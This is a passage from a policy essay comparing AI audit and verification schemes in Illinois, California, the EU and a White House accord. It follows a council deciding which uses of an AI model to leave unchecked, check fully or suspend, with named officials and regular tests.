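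Several governments have also recently turned to outside audits, mostly to prevent catastrophes. Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), it goes further than the laws of California and New York by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The audit requirement does not start until January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). The official summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that the developers' main duties concern catastrophic risk, cybersecurity and serious safety incidents, so a developer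 could pass the audit even if its chatbot routinely gave people in Illinois the wrong deadlines for appeals.

California's governor signed two bills in September 2026. As CIO Dive reports, one sets out how third-party organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and the other creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* lists safety, risk and safeguards among the things these organisations would assess. Although the laws are not mainly about fidelity, they could eventually help buyers everywhere, because a council could hire a registered auditor to test for it.

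In the European Union, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand documents from providers, evaluate models, require changes and impose fines. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses this risk alongside the catastrophic risks covered by California law. The Act's transparency duties are closer to the council's concerns, because they require companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI and to mark AI-generated content. However, these disclosures don't tell a resident whether the AI's answer is right.

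*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI firms signed the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026. Each firm is to have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the firm's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and sets no single testing method.

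| Scheme | What it verifies | Are truthfulness and fidelity in scope? |
|---|---|---|
| Full Fact's tests | Chatbots' answers to selected questions | Truthfulness is, but fidelity to a sender is not |
| Illinois audits | Developers' compliance with duties on catastrophic risk | No |
| California's verification scheme | Compliance with state law, and the independence of auditors | Only where a law or a client asks for them |
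| EU rules for general-purpose models | Providers' documents and their handling of systemic risk | Not in ordinary answers and summaries |
| EU transparency duties | Disclosure that AI is involved | No |
| White House accord | Whether a company's own controls work | Not specifically |

Companies' own safety frameworks can leave out communication too. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would handle persuasion outside its main framework for severe risks, through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. An audit against that framework alone would not cover how the company's models persuade people.

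### Can a certificate create unearned trust?

These schemes could make people trust AI more than they should. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, one aim of the accord is to give customers and the public greater confidence that advanced AI is safe. A councillor who hears that a model has passed an independent audit may conclude that its answers are accurate, even if the auditor checked only whether it could help someone attack a power station. Papademas and colleagues warn of "ethicswashing", in which an organisation makes a show of ethical commitment without doing anything substantial. But even an honest company could mislead the councillor, because people easily take "audited" to mean "correct".

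Even a serious audit may cover less than people assume. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. OpenAI may ask one of them, Apollo Research, to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired think the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. They may hold a grudge, but they know from experience how the company works with outsiders.

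An imperfect audit can give false assurance, but the alternative is usually the supplier's own word, which people also trust too much. A good auditor can limit the false assurance by stating the version tested, the task, the date and what it could not examine. Apollo can explain how any removed evidence affects its conclusions, and can disclose any refusal by OpenAI to confirm something an employee told Apollo.

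This reply works for an assessor, who will read the report, but not for a resident who sees only a badge. The council should therefore ask its supplier for audit reports but not put an "independently audited" badge next to the assistant's answers. A link to the housing rule would take up the same space and let the resident check the answer.

### What the council decides

The council reaches five verdicts and, following Lumbroso's proposal, records what would change each one:

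| Use | Verdict | Main reason | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recycling days, except medical waste | Unchecked within limits | At most about 4% of answers are wrong, and errors do little harm | 10 wrong answers in a weekly sample of 100 |
| Appeal deadlines | Every output checked | No practical test could show that 99.9% of answers are right | Any wrong deadline shown to a tenant |
| Parking permits | Do not use yet | Nobody has tested these answers, and neighbouring councils have similar rules | A test like the one for recycling |
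| Letters about housing or health | Do not use in place of the letter | A rare fault could harm many families before anyone noticed | A much larger fidelity test, and an audit that finds most planted faults |
| Other letters | Unchecked within limits | Officials missed no more with summaries than with full letters | An omission that would have changed a decision |

For appeals, the assistant asks what kind of decision the tenant has received, then shows the matching entry from the housing officer's list. The officer checks every entry before it goes on the list, and the tenant checks that the entry's heading matches the one on her letter. If it doesn't, or she isn't sure, she can call a person. The council also keeps the phone line open on Saturday mornings, because a tenant who gets her letter on a Friday evening may have little time left to appeal.

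The decision to read housing and health letters in full is the most debatable. They make up 200 of the 500 letters a week. Reading them takes 20 hours, and reading summaries of the other 300 takes 5. The total of 25 hours is half the original 50, but reading only summaries would take about 8. A councillor could object that officials who read full letters also miss things, and that in the fidelity test they missed no fewer than those who read summaries. But a fault in the assistant could affect every family that mentions a wheelchair, not just one official's cases. The council decides that avoiding this risk is worth about 17 extra hours a week, and agrees to review the decision after a year.

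Somebody has to check that the conditions hold. The housing officer is responsible for the list of deadlines, and the assessor runs the weekly tests and reads a sample of the letters that officials know only from summaries. Once a year a neighbouring council marks some of the same answers without seeing the first set of marks, and gets the same service in return. Each use has a named official who can suspend it the same day without asking the supplier, and it stays suspended until the assistant passes a new test.
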